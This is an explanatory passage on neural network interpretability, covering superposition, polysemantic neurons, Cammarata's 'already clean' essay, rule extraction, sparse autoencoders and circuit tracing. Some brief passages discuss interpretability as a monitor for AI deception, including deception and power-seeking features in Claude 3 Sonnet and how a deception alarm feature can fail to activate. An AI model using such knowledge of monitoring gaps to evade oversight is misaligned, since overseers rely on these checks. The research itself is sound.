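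The first overlapping features came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. For example, a network can store two features, x1 and x2, in a single hidden value, h = x1 − x2. It can then read x1 as ReLU(h) and x2 as ReLU(−h), and both readings are exact as long as only one feature is present. If both are present at equal strength, they cancel out and both readings are zero.

Sparsity helps because it makes such collisions rare. If each feature appears independently in a fraction p of inputs, representing one more feature helps on a fraction p of them, but any two particular features collide on only p². Lowering p from 10% to 1% makes the benefit ten times smaller but the collisions a hundred times rarer. ReLU is essential because overlapping features also produce faint false readings when only one of them is present. A negative bias followed by ReLU can remove these readings, while a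 purely linear network has to pass them on.

### Five features in two dimensions

Bushnaq and colleagues, who used the same toy network to test parameter decomposition, note that the directions can form a regular polygon for certain numbers of features and dimensions. For example, five features in two dimensions can point to the corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If all five directions have a length of 1, an active feature causes a reading on each of the others equal to the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The bias is −0.31.

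| Feature | Reading with 1 active | After bias and ReLU | Reading with 1 and 3 active | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the bias removes the false readings on features 2 and 5, and the network's output is nonzero only for feature 1. That output is 0.69 instead of 1, but making all the directions about 20% longer and adjusting the bias would correct this.

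When features 1 and 3 are both active, the network's output shows only feature 2, which is absent. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to a point exactly in the direction of feature 2, at 62% of its length. The two hidden values are therefore the same as if feature 2 had been present at 62% strength, so no method of reading them could distinguish the two cases.

The network handles pairs of neighbouring features correctly. When features 1 and 2 are both active, each gets a value of 1.31, which the bias reduces to 1.00, and the other three stay at zero. In total, the network gets five of the ten possible pairs right.

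How well the pentagon works depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five features appears in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, about 2% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each appears in half of all inputs, the figure is 84%. The alternative is to keep only two features, at right angles, which represents those two perfectly but loses the other three every time they occur. The pentagon is clearly better when features are rare but a poor choice when they are common.

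The example also shows how superposition would look to someone recording one neuron at a time. The first hidden value, which lies along the direction of feature 1, rises for features 1, 2 and 5 and falls for 3 and 4. If those features were dogs, apples, hearts, flags and shoes, the neuron would seem to respond to a meaningless mixture, even though the network represents five separate things.

Interference is much milder in larger spaces. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so a network can fit many more than 1,000 features with only slight false readings. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) analyzes a variant with separate tables for writing and reading the features. When there are very many features, every feature is read equally strongly, and the false readings are small and average out to zero.

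All of this can happen even when features are equally important, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) assumes. The network can keep features at right angles as long as it represents no more of them than it has dimensions. Beyond that number, features have to overlap, and under some conditions the network overlaps some features and still drops others.

### Evidence from real language models

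These are toy networks whose designers chose the features in advance. The clearest evidence from full-sized models concerns tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes. A model may have to distinguish tens of thousands of tokens in a space of a few thousand dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles to each other.

MIT researchers Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore examined the output layers of four families of open models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, they found that the models represented all tokens, even rare ones, using directions that overlapped. The overlap shrank in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. In their toy model, doubling m roughly halved the error, which may help explain why larger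 language models make better predictions.

This is good evidence that directions overlap in the space between layers, but we can infer little from it about individual neurons. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, and all the neurons read from and write to a shared list of 1,600 values. Their directions in that list would have to overlap even if every neuron had only one meaning. Superposition may therefore be common between layers even in a network whose neurons are mostly easy to label.

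### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Conversely, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as an observation about what a neuron responds to, and superposition as one possible explanation of it. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons.

In the post's simplest alternative, the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. Suppose two features have values x1 and x2, neuron A equals x1 + x2, and neuron B equals x1 − x2. Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. But there are only two features in two dimensions, and they don't interfere with each other. Half the sum of A and B gives x1, and half the difference gives x2.

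Two features can also end up on the same neuron by chance. If a neuron's random starting weights make it respond slightly to two things, training may strengthen both responses, even if other neurons are unused. For example, if 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron, even though about 900 neurons would have no feature.

In other cases, the neuron has one meaning that the observer doesn't know. A comment on the same post imagines a neuron that responds more when a system is warmer and when two separate gases mix. An observer who had never heard of entropy, a measure of disorder in physics, would conclude that the neuron was polysemantic. Similarly, *polysemanticity is a misnomer*, a post written after a look at GPT-2 XL's neurons, suggests that people whose language has separate words for pedestrian gates and vehicle gates might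 think the English word "gate" has two meanings.

Finally, some features take up more than one direction. Each circle from modular addition, for example, takes up two dimensions, and the numbers on it differ in angle rather than in strength. In the network with the 113-hour clock, one of the two values at frequency 14 is the cosine of this angle. It is above 0.99 only for the numbers 0, 8, 16, 97 and 105. These five numbers would seem unrelated to a reader who saw only that value, but they are next to each other on the circle. In 2024, other researchers at MIT reported that language models such as GPT-2 and Mistral 7B also arrange the days of the week in a circle.

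A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs is therefore weak evidence for superposition. The same pattern could just as well come from a rotated set of features, a chance pairing, a concept people don't recognize, or a slice through a larger shape.

### The claim that networks are "already clean"

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who had moved to Goodfire, published the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". He wrote that he and much of his field had misread the classic evidence for arbitrary mixing. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary, says that he had earlier come away from this research pessimistic about its future.

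Cammarata's main example is unit 4e:55. He looked again at the images that activate it and asked what single thing they might have in common. His answer was a V shape, which appears both in the pointed face of a cat and in the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he told MIT Technology Review he saw this in about five seconds, after spending thousands of hours on the model.

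A clever reader can find something in common between almost any two pictures, so the V shape needs more support than the cats and cars that suggested it. The neuron's other responses provide some. It also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes push its value down. It does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. None of this follows from a label like "cats and cars". Cammarata also reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a particular pose across dogs, cars and other objects.

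In a revision on 30 October, he clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature that connects them. The V shape helps explain why the neuron responds, but someone looking only at this neuron still can't tell whether a picture shows a cat or a car.

Cammarata proposes that much of the remaining mixture comes from a process he calls recursive generalization. In this process, a neuron acquires new triggers during training that are related to the ones it already has. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself". Because that phrase doesn't contain "iy", someone who saw only the first and last triggers would think they were unrelated.

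Generalization puts similar features together because the network can treat them alike, which is close to what Hinton and his co-authors described in 1986 with the apes. Superposition instead puts unrelated features together because they rarely occur at the same time. Cammarata accepts superposition as a possible cause of polysemantic neurons, alongside poor tools, poor explanations and poorly trained networks, but he now thinks it explains little.

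He describes another neuron that at first looked like a true mixture. It responded mostly to "pr", but also to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses and to some Bengali text. The strings turned out to be encoded words containing "pr", and translating the Bengali suggested a link to "pr" as well. He writes that polysemanticity is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron", in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*.

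### What the audits counted

The essay's broader claim is based on audits of language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. He estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 study, have one main meaning.

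Unlike ReLU neurons, the neurons in many newer language models can have negative values. Such a neuron may do one job when its value is positive and another when it is negative. If an auditor counts the positive and negative ends of its activity (its poles) separately, they would record two units with one meaning each instead of one neuron with two meanings. Some of the pieces in Goodfire's parameter decomposition behaved similarly.

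The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, as thezvi points out, so they don't show an increase. They come from different models, and one is a percentage of neurons while the other is a percentage of poles.

The two results for GPT-2 XL are easier to compare because they come from the same network. The sample of 500 is large enough, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. But the tools have changed since 2023, and so has the standard for a neuron. In 2023, an explanation had to predict about half of the variation in a neuron's activations. The new figure counts neurons with one main meaning. Suppose a neuron's main meaning accounts for 40% of the variation and many weak responses account for the rest. Even a perfect description of that meaning would predict less than half of the variation, so the neuron would fail the 2023 test, but an auditor looking for one main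 meaning could reasonably pass it.

No one outside Goodfire can yet say how much of the increase comes from better tools and how much from the easier standard. Cammarata worked with modern AI tools, and Head Topics notes that the Qwen figures depend on the chosen thresholds. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) reports that Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and has promised a technical paper detailing the language-model experiments.

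It would be a useful control for the auditors to also judge made-up neurons, whose examples are drawn at random from several real neurons. They could then measure how often people or AI tools find "one main job" where there is none. Without that figure, it is hard to know how impressive 90% is.

Some independent evidence points toward Cammarata's view. Months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of language models were as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, which are separate models trained to untangle a layer's activations. They then used neurons directly to trace how a model produces its answers. If this holds up widely, researchers may often not need the separate model. But sparse means that few neurons matter at a time, and each of those could still have several meanings.

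### Objections to the essay

An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Many interpretability researchers were calmer, and some simply called the work fine, according to a post that thezvi quotes.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and was the first author of the study of modular addition, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that his main objection is to Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning, which he considers too loose. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

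Cammarata says that researchers should think of a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network treats those meanings as similar. This may well describe how the "iy" neuron came about, but a reader who knows only the label "iy" would not predict that the neuron responds to "do it yourself". To use the neuron in an explanation, they would need the full list of its offshoots, as they would for a polysemantic neuron. The practical gain from grouping the meanings depends on how many offshoots there are and how much they affect the output.

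Nanda also doubts that labelling neurons can guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is fanciful, but if a network stores a concept as a pattern across many neurons, each neuron can have a clear label while the pattern means something that none of the labels describes.

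Cammarata answers that each neuron researchers explain limits what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding one part of it. He also warns against looking for a single "deception" feature, because the building blocks of deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that is hard to know without examining the network. He and Nanda agree that combinations of neurons matter, but Cammarata expects these to become readable once the neurons have labels, an idea he calls highly speculative.

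A related objection in the coverage is that researchers have to explain how neurons connect to form circuits. The audits assign meanings to neurons but do not trace how those neurons produce the output. The study of modular addition did both, but only for a very small network.

Goodfire, which was worth $1.25 billion in February according to IBTimes UK, has a commercial interest in neurons being readable. Its *intentional design* says the company is developing the science and technology to steer the training of models, which readable neurons would make easier to do and to sell. But Cammarata is arguing against his own published work. Goodfire's research on parameter decomposition would also be less useful if neurons were already the right parts to study, because it looks for mechanisms that are spread over many units.

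## What an explanation of a network leaves out

Even if every neuron had a clear label, people would still need an account of how the neurons together produce an answer, and it would have to be much shorter than the network itself. Researchers usually build a simpler model that imitates the network and study that instead. The replacement model's fidelity is how closely it matches the original.

The bank's one-line rule is an ideal replacement for the three-neuron loan network because it is simpler and makes the same decision for every applicant. With larger networks, people usually have to choose between a description they can follow and one that is accurate.

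### Decision trees that imitate a network

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a verdict. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, a procedure that builds a decision tree from a trained network:

1. The network classifies all the training examples. The tree will learn from the network's answers, whether or not they are right.
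2. The procedure chooses the question that best separates the examples to which the network gave different answers. One question can combine several conditions, such as "Do at least two of these three statements hold?"
3. It repeats this for the examples on each branch. Few training examples reach the lower branches, so it makes up new ones that fit the answers so far and has the network classify them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples for each question.
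4. It always extends the branch with the most to gain, measured as the share of examples that reach the branch × (1 − fidelity on that branch). A branch that 40% of examples reach, with 90% fidelity, scores 0.04. One that only 10% reach, with 50% fidelity, scores 0.05 and comes first.
5. It closes a branch once the network gives nearly all the examples there the same answer, and it stops when the tree has 15 questions.

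Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity, the percentage of held-out test examples on which the tree and the network give the same answer. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that are correct. None of their networks had more than 40 hidden neurons.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | Accuracy of a tree learned from the data | Fidelity of TREPAN's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
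| Gene promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Party from voting record | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The trees that imitated a network were more accurate than those that a standard program learned directly from the data, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They were also small, with about ten questions each. But a fidelity of 94.1% means that for about one heart patient in 17, the tree explains a diagnosis that the network did not make. Even when the tree and the network agree, they may reach their answers in different ways. TREPAN uses only the network's outputs, and the Clock and Pizza networks showed that very different methods can give the same answers.

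The loan network illustrates why higher fidelity takes a larger tree. The boundary between lending and refusing is a sloping line, debt payments = 0.4 × income. Each question in the tree tests only one quantity, so it can only divide applicants along a horizontal or vertical line, and the tree has to approximate the slope with a staircase. If all incomes up to $5,000 and all debt payments up to $2,000 are equally common, the best tree with one question matches the network's decision for 75% of applicants. Three questions give 87.5%, 15 give about 97%, and 99% takes 49 questions. A reader of the 49-question tree would have trouble noticing that it approximates a single linear equation.

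Adding questions to a decision tree doesn't always make it match a network more closely. In his doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) used TREPAN to build a tree that imitated a network forecasting whether the dollar would rise or fall against the German mark. The first question brought the tree's fidelity to nearly 80%, and adding up to 30 more hardly raised it. Many of the network's forecasts were close to zero and flipped between a slight rise and a slight fall, which the tree could not reproduce. Yet trading on the tree's forecasts would have been nearly as profitable as trading on the network's, because the tree matched the network better on large movements. The fidelity score counted every disagreement equally, including those that made little difference to a trader.

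Craven designed TREPAN on the conjecture that, in many domains, no concise description of a network is perfectly faithful to it. Later attempts with larger networks fit this conjecture well.

### Longer rule lists for larger networks

A method that uses the network's internals could in principle do better than one that uses only its outputs. Several such methods produce lists of if-then rules. They start at the output and work backwards, replacing each condition on a hidden neuron with rules about the layer before it. If a rule has three conditions and each one turns into four rules, this gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules after a single layer. If each of those rules also has three conditions that turn into four rules each, there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 after the next layer.

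*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) avoids this multiplication by replacing all the conditions of a rule at once with rules that refer directly to the network's inputs. Its method, ECLAIRE, runs in polynomial time in the number of examples, while the earlier methods take exponential time.

One test of ECLAIRE used a version of the staircase lamp. The network had ten inputs between 0 and 1. It had to round the first two to "off" or "on", output whether exactly one was on, and ignore the other eight. Four rules are enough to describe this task perfectly. ECLAIRE produced 87 rules on average, which agreed with the network 91.4% of the time. The two earlier methods produced averages of 3,337 and 9,150 rules, which agreed about 88% of the time. A method that used only the network's outputs on the training examples found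 no rules, which is a good argument for examining the inside of the network.

| Task | Hidden layers | Rules from ECLAIRE | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer type | 2 | 48 | 94.7% |
| Lamp with eight irrelevant inputs | 3 | 87 | 91.4% |
| Particle physics, 19,020 examples | 3 | 396 | 87.4% |
| Recognising 26 letters | 2 | 1,219 | 55.7% |
| Particle physics, 130,065 examples | 5 | 1,485 | 94.6% |

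Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that the number of rules grows with the amount of data and the size of the model. On the largest task, where the network had only 248 hidden neurons, the simpler method that ignored the network's interior reached 94.1% with 151 rules. Looking inside raised that by half a percentage point but required ten times as many rules.

Few researchers have tried such methods on deep networks. According to the review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), most of the methods were proposed for networks with at most three hidden layers. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) describes extracting rules from an entire deep network as impractical, but reports that some individual layers have rules that are easy to explain. Later researchers also studied one layer at a time, but replaced if-then rules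 with more flexible descriptions.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list of features. It is a small neural network in its own right. Its first layer takes the activations, x, and computes a strength for each feature, using a weighted sum and ReLU. Its second layer tries to rebuild x by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

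x̂ = b + f1d1 + f2d2 + ...

Here f1 is the strength of the first feature, d1 is its direction, b is a list of biases and x̂ is the reconstruction. If all the directions have a length of 1, training minimises

L = |x − x̂|² + λ × (f1 + f2 + ...)

averaged over many inputs. The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero. The number λ sets how much error the developers will accept for a simpler description.

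The penalty makes the autoencoder learn to slightly underestimate the strength of features. If x contains a single feature at strength 1 and λ is 0.2, describing it exactly gives a loss of 0.2, all from the penalty. Describing it at strength 0.9 gives a lower loss of 0.19, with 0.01 from the error and 0.18 from the penalty.

The sparsity penalty can also lead to a wrong description. In the pentagon from the previous section, features 1 and 3 together produce the same two hidden values as feature 2 at 62% strength. Both descriptions reconstruct the values perfectly, but the penalty is 2λ for the true one and 0.62λ for the false one. Training therefore favours the false description, unless features 1 and 3 occur together too rarely to affect training.

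Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The rest could be noise, features the autoencoders didn't learn, or structure that can't be described as a set of features.

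Many features had a recognisable meaning. One responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. Others responded to errors in code, or to the same concept in several languages. The researchers chose their first four examples for being easy to interpret, and warned that these did not represent the features as a whole.

A feature that responds to a concept might still have no influence on what the model writes. To test this, Templeton and colleagues changed the strengths of features while the model was running. The output changed in ways that fitted their interpretations of the features, including those related to deception, bias and the pursuit of power. Such a test shows that a feature can influence the output, but making it artificially strong may have effects that it doesn't have at its usual strength.

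Larger autoencoders also left a larger share of their features unused. In the smallest, about 2% of the features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the largest, about 65% never did, which left roughly 12 million in use. Templeton and colleagues say that their set of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous ways to check whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. The lack of rigorous checks is the more serious problem, because adding features would not solve it.

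### Tracing a computation through the layers

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, but not how the model computes the activations at the next. Circuit tracing, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, imitates that computation. As Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers train a set of features to reproduce what each layer of neurons does to its input. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. The features then replace the neurons, while the attention layers stay as they are.

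When researchers replaced all the neurons in an 18-layer model with features, the new model's most likely next token matched the original's in only about half of the test passages. They can get an exact match for a single prompt, but only by copying the original model's attention patterns and normalisation factors (which rescale its activations) and adding a correction at each layer for whatever the features fail to reproduce.

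The correction would produce an exact match even if all the features were useless, so the match is no evidence for the explanation. A better measure is how much of the output passes through the features rather than through the corrections. Because the trace copies the attention patterns, it also cannot explain why the model moved information from one word to another.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies circuit tracing to GPT-2 Small on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. The researchers graphed the features active on this prompt and the connections between them. Most of the influence ran from the "11" in "1711", through the layers, to the position where the model predicts the next token.

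The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" was in layer 8. In other texts, it responded to later years in lists of dates, including one in Roman numerals. On the war prompt, it made years up to about 12 less likely and later ones more likely, especially those after 60. Another feature was active only when the first year ended in a number from 6 to 14. It made answers from 10 to about 30 more likely and higher ones less likely.

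These features make sense, but they differ from an earlier explanation of the same behaviour. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found neurons in GPT-2 Small that suppress years before the first year and promote years after it, whatever the first year is. The layer-8 feature showed no clear dependence on the first year. It could favour 62 even when the war began in 1790, which would wrongly put the war's end before its start.

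This is also hard to reconcile with the texts that activate the feature, where it picks out later years. Goodfire is unsure why, but suggests that its measurement isolates the effect of one feature, while in the model all the features interact. The results may differ from the earlier explanation partly because Hanna and his co-authors used many prompts to find their neurons, whereas Goodfire chose its features with one prompt, which would have missed features that specialise in other years. Goodfire considers the results a successful replication, but also a hint that the replacement model breaks the computation down differently from the neurons. Its replacement model predicted 59% of tokens correctly, in line with Anthropic's results.

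The replacement is also much larger than the model. Barez and colleagues give its number of parameters as

e × d² × (L² + 3L) / 2

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of values the layers share, and e is the number of features per value. For GPT-2 Small, with L = 12, d = 768 and Goodfire's choice of e = 64, this comes to 3.4 billion, about 27 times as many as in the model itself. The explanation is simpler only in the sense that few of its parts are active at a time: about 79 features per token, out of 589,824.

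### Different explanations of one network

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations may learn different features. Even when the training runs differ only in their random starting values, often fewer than half of the features are the same in both, according to Barez and colleagues. This makes it risky to say that a model "has" a feature because one autoencoder found it.

The instability affects some features more than others. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare or context-specific ones vary, and broad groups of related features are more consistent than their individual members. Researchers who want to rely on a feature can train several autoencoders and check whether it appears in each, although this takes more computing power.

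Research on rule extraction also suggests that an unstable explanation can be the fault of the method rather than a sign that the network has no stable structure. One older method produced an average of 3,337 rules for the lamp task, with a standard deviation of 6,281. Its developers suspected that some networks were inherently harder to interpret than others, depending on their random starting values. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead blamed the method, because small differences in the training data multiplied at every layer. ECLAIRE's results on the same task varied by only 16 rules.

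But some of the ambiguity may lie in the activations. If the features' directions are nearly at right angles to each other, mathematicians can guarantee that only one set of features fits the activations. When the directions overlap more, several combinations of features can produce the same activations, as in the pentagon. Barez and colleagues think high overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models. They recommend treating the features from an autoencoder as one valid approximate description among several, not as the true parts of the model.

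Two different descriptions of a network can both be accurate, just as a chemist and a cook can both describe a cake accurately in different units. The ambiguity matters when the descriptions lead to different predictions about an intervention, such as what the model will do if someone removes a feature. Researchers can then test which prediction is right.

### Readable features from untrained networks

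In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied what sparse autoencoders find in a network that has learned nothing. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models in which they had replaced the trained parameters with random numbers.

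A language model explained each feature from examples, as GPT-4 had done for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. To score each explanation, the model used it to judge whether the words marked in a text were those that activated the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model overlapped, but in the smallest models the trained version scored higher. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word received new random values.

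A random network can produce readable features because it still treats the same word the same way each time. If "Tuesday" always enters as the same list of values, some trace of it remains after many random multiplications, and an autoencoder can find a "Tuesday" feature. That feature is real, but it reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned. The control removed even this consistency between a word and its values.

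Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that autoencoders find something of value in trained models. When they measured how many different words activated each feature, they found that features in the random models usually responded to one word or a few. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also responds to pictures, so it is hard to explain as a response to a single word.

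We would expect a good explanation of a trained network to get a high average score for readability, but Heap and colleagues show that a random network can get one too, even though it has learned nothing to explain. They recommend always including a random network for comparison. Influence on the output is another way to tell trained and random networks apart, since a random model writes nonsense whichever feature someone amplifies.

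### When another part takes over

Removing a part and watching what happens seems a more direct test than reading its label. But the result can be misleading if other parts respond to the removal. Here is a small network in which this happens, for a positive input x:

- h1 = ReLU(x)
- h2 = ReLU(x − h1)
- y = h1 + h2

If x is 1, h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and the output is 1. Setting h1 to zero makes h2 rise to 1, so the output stays the same. Setting h2 to zero doesn't change the output either. Someone who removed one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters, although h1 normally produces the output and removing both neurons reduces it to zero.

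The remedy is to remove h1 while holding h2 at its original value of 0. The output then falls to 0, which shows what h1 was contributing. In a network with many parts, researchers have to decide which ones to hold fixed, and what they learn depends on that choice. Holding h2 fixed shows how the network produces its answer now, whereas letting it change shows what would happen if h1 failed.

Barez and colleagues list three tests for a feature. If removing the feature does not remove the concept from the model's answers, other features may express the concept too. If activating it alone does not produce the expected behaviour, it may be only part of the mechanism. If it has effects unrelated to its label, the label is too narrow. Circuit tracing complicates the first test because it keeps the original normalisation factors. If removing a feature would have changed those factors in the real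 model, the trace gives the wrong prediction.

### Difficult in practice or in principle

More computing power or better methods might remove some of these obstacles, but others would remain. For example, when two combinations of features produce the same activations, researchers can't tell from the activations alone which features were present, although they may be able to tell from the input.

The size of an explanation is harder to classify. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network, one in which information only moves forwards, has a decision tree that matches it exactly, so an exact explanation always exists. Each question in the tree uses a weighted sum of all the inputs to determine whether a particular neuron is active. Once the questions are answered, the rest of the network is a single linear formula.

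But according to *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), the number of questions grows exponentially with the number of neurons and layers. The loan network with two layers of 50 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible patterns of active and inactive neurons, so its tree would be too large for anyone to store or read.

But most of those patterns may be impossible. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer is active on one side of a line across the plane of possible applicants. Fifty lines can divide a plane into at most 1,276 regions, far fewer than 2⁵⁰. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) builds only the branches that are needed. For a fixed number of inputs, outputs and layers, the size of its tree grows as a power of layer width, not exponentially.

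That power can still be large. With 20 inputs, 50 neurons can create more than 100 trillion regions in the first layer alone. Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the network has a handful of inputs, like some machine controllers, or thousands, like an image classifier.

These are also upper limits for networks of a given size, and a trained network may be much simpler. The two hidden neurons of the first loan network could form four patterns, but both are active for any applicant with an income. Only one pattern occurs, so the exact tree shrinks to the bank's rule.

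The length of an explanation also depends on the language it uses. The network that learned modular addition has 512 ReLU neurons, and an exact tree for it could be astronomically large. Nanda and colleagues described most of what it does with five waves and some school trigonometry. So a proof that no short explanation of one type exists doesn't rule out a short explanation of another type, though it doesn't help us find one.

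None of this guarantees that typical networks are easy to explain, and sometimes people care about the worst case. A summary that is right for 99% of inputs is fine for understanding how a model usually works, but it may leave out the rare and dangerous behaviour that someone is looking for.

### What can be read in large models

A complete trace of the largest models is still a distant goal. A model with 80 layers that share 8,192 values, about the shape of a 70-billion-parameter language model, would need a replacement with roughly 7 trillion parameters, even at 32 features per value. Training a replacement for Gemma-2-9B, which has about 9 billion parameters, takes an estimated 3,844 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Barez and colleagues found few published uses of the method and only limited systematic research on how its fidelity changes with scale. They report that the replacement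 imitates the original model better on factual recall and grammar than on arithmetic or complex reasoning, which are among the abilities people most want to understand.

Finding single concepts in a network is much more practical. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, including some that matter for safety. But they warn against reading too much into the existence of a feature for deception. A model needs some representation of lying to summarise a detective novel, so having one does not show that the model itself lies.

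Such a feature, if used as an alarm, may also fail to activate when it should. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that does not activate on "short", because a more specific feature for "short" activates in its place. The penalty in the autoencoder's training encourages this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "is the word short" as two directions at right angles, each at strength 1. Describing them with two features incurs a penalty of 2λ, while a single feature that points between them needs a strength of only 1.41 and incurs a penalty of 1.41λ.

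By the same logic, a general feature for deception could miss a common type of deception that has its own feature. Researchers can look for such gaps by training a simple classifier on labelled examples of the concept and finding inputs where the classifier responds but the feature does not. This requires them to know in advance which concept they are looking for and to have examples of it.

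## How learning from examples lets a network adapt

People can change what a network does without any of the explanations in the previous section, by collecting examples of the behaviour they want and training the network again. Developers of older AI systems could read all the knowledge stored in their systems, but whenever the world changed, they had to work out what to change and write the changes themselves.

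### Rules that people revise by hand

An expert system is a program that holds specialist knowledge as if-then rules, like the bank's rule about debt payments. One of the best-known is R1 (later XCON), which the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) began using in 1981 to configure computers for its customers. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites estimates that XCON had as many as 6,000 rules. DEC estimated that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year. If the same share of the rules changed, that was 2,400 to 3,000 rules a year, or about ten to twelve every working day. No single person could keep up with all the changes, so DEC divided the rules into modules and let maintainers specialise.

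Adding a rule is easy, but knowing what else it changes is harder. Suppose the bank, which refuses anyone with a debt share above 40%, adds a second rule, "Lend to anyone who has repaid an earlier loan in full." Each rule is clear by itself, but an applicant with a debt share of 50% who has repaid an earlier loan meets the conditions of both, so the bank has to decide which rule takes priority. *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* reports that adding rules to rule-based systems invariably affected their existing performance. Anyone can find a conflict between two rules by reading them, but a system with 6,000 rules has almost 18 million pairs to check.

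Better tools can make this work easier. Wright and colleagues, at AT&T, built a system for configuring telephone equipment, some of which changed nearly as fast as DEC's products. On one type of shelf, two kinds of circuit pack share seven slots, so a rule limits the number of the first kind to 7 minus the number of the second. If engineers designed a shelf with eight slots, someone would change the 7 to an 8. The rule language flagged many contradictions automatically, and product experts could read the entries and correct them. The developers reported no major problems in writing the rules, though they were judging their own system. But sales staff still could not use the system to order a new feature until someone had described it.

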